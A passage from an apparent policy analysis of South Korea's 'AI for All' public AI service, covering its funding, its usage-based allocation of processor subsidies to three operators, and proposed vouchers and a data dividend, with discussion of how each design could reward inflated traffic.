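On costs, Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, said on 21 July that the state would carry the risk at the start and withdraw once the market could support itself, 최 reported. The ministry has since said that operators may carry advertising as long as it does not seriously disrupt the service, and officials do not expect paid premium tiers before the second half of 2027, according to Financial News' *'AI for All' Government Subsidies to be Differentiatedly Distributed to 3 Companies* (2026). Cheaper hardware might also help. Baek Jun-ho, who runs the Korean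 chip company FuriosaAI, hopes Korean chips will eventually produce 70–80% of the programme's tokens.

These replies explain who will fund the services at first, but not how the services will cover their costs later. The 2027 budget comes to about 1,400 won a month for each of 15 million users, while Koreans who pay for AI spend an average of roughly 36,000 won a month. The real gap is smaller, because subscription prices cover much more than computing and the operators are also investing. Still, the budget relies on most people being light users.

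The end date for support has also changed. Kim Won-bae wrote that Bae once told the cabinet the service would be free through 2028, after which private companies would take the lead. By September the ministry expected to keep the budget at the same level or higher until 2030.

### What usage-based support rewards

From 2027 the ministry will divide the 170 billion won for processors according to how much people use each service. Financial News reported that the ministry will settle the amounts after each quarter or half-year. An operator with few users will get less but stay in the programme. If use split 50–30–20, for example, the three operators would receive 85, 51 and 34 billion won.

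This is a sensible way to avoid paying for idle processors, and unlike a fixed grant, it gives operators a reason to get people to come back. But heavier use doesn't always mean an agent is more useful. One that books the right table at the first attempt may generate less traffic than one that needs three. The ministry has not published its formula. If it counts tokens, long-winded answers would earn more, and KT would lose credit for the tokens its Token Factory saves. If it counts users, operators could gain by pushing the service at people who open it once. Including completed tasks would help, but the ministry would need a reliable way to check that they were completed.

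There is also a risk that the leader pulls further ahead. More processors mean faster answers or better models, which attract more users, and more users bring more processors. The 10 billion won that each operator receives regardless of use offsets this only slightly.

### Vouchers and the data dividend

The vouchers and "data dividend" that Edaily reported on 1 December are still under study. The government hopes they would encourage competition and attract users. According to 최, one option is to charge a subscription and return at least as much in local currency, a kind of voucher for neighbourhood shops.

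The current plan funds services according to how much people use them. Vouchers would instead fund the service each person chooses, which would give operators less reason to inflate traffic. However, people who find apps difficult, the group the programme is mainly meant to reach, might never claim a voucher.

The data dividend would pay people for the data their use creates. 박 reported that in July Bae had proposed returning tokens and revenue to citizens. At the December meeting, Bae suggested converting shared activity data into mileage points, and President Lee proposed giving points to people who use AI for All to study.

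Even a small dividend of 1,000 won a month for 15 million users would cost 180 billion won a year, more than the whole processor budget for 2027. A payment that grew with use would also tempt some people to send meaningless requests, which would take up processors and produce poor training data. To avoid this, the government would have to pay for useful data instead of volume, but it has not explained how it would identify useful data.
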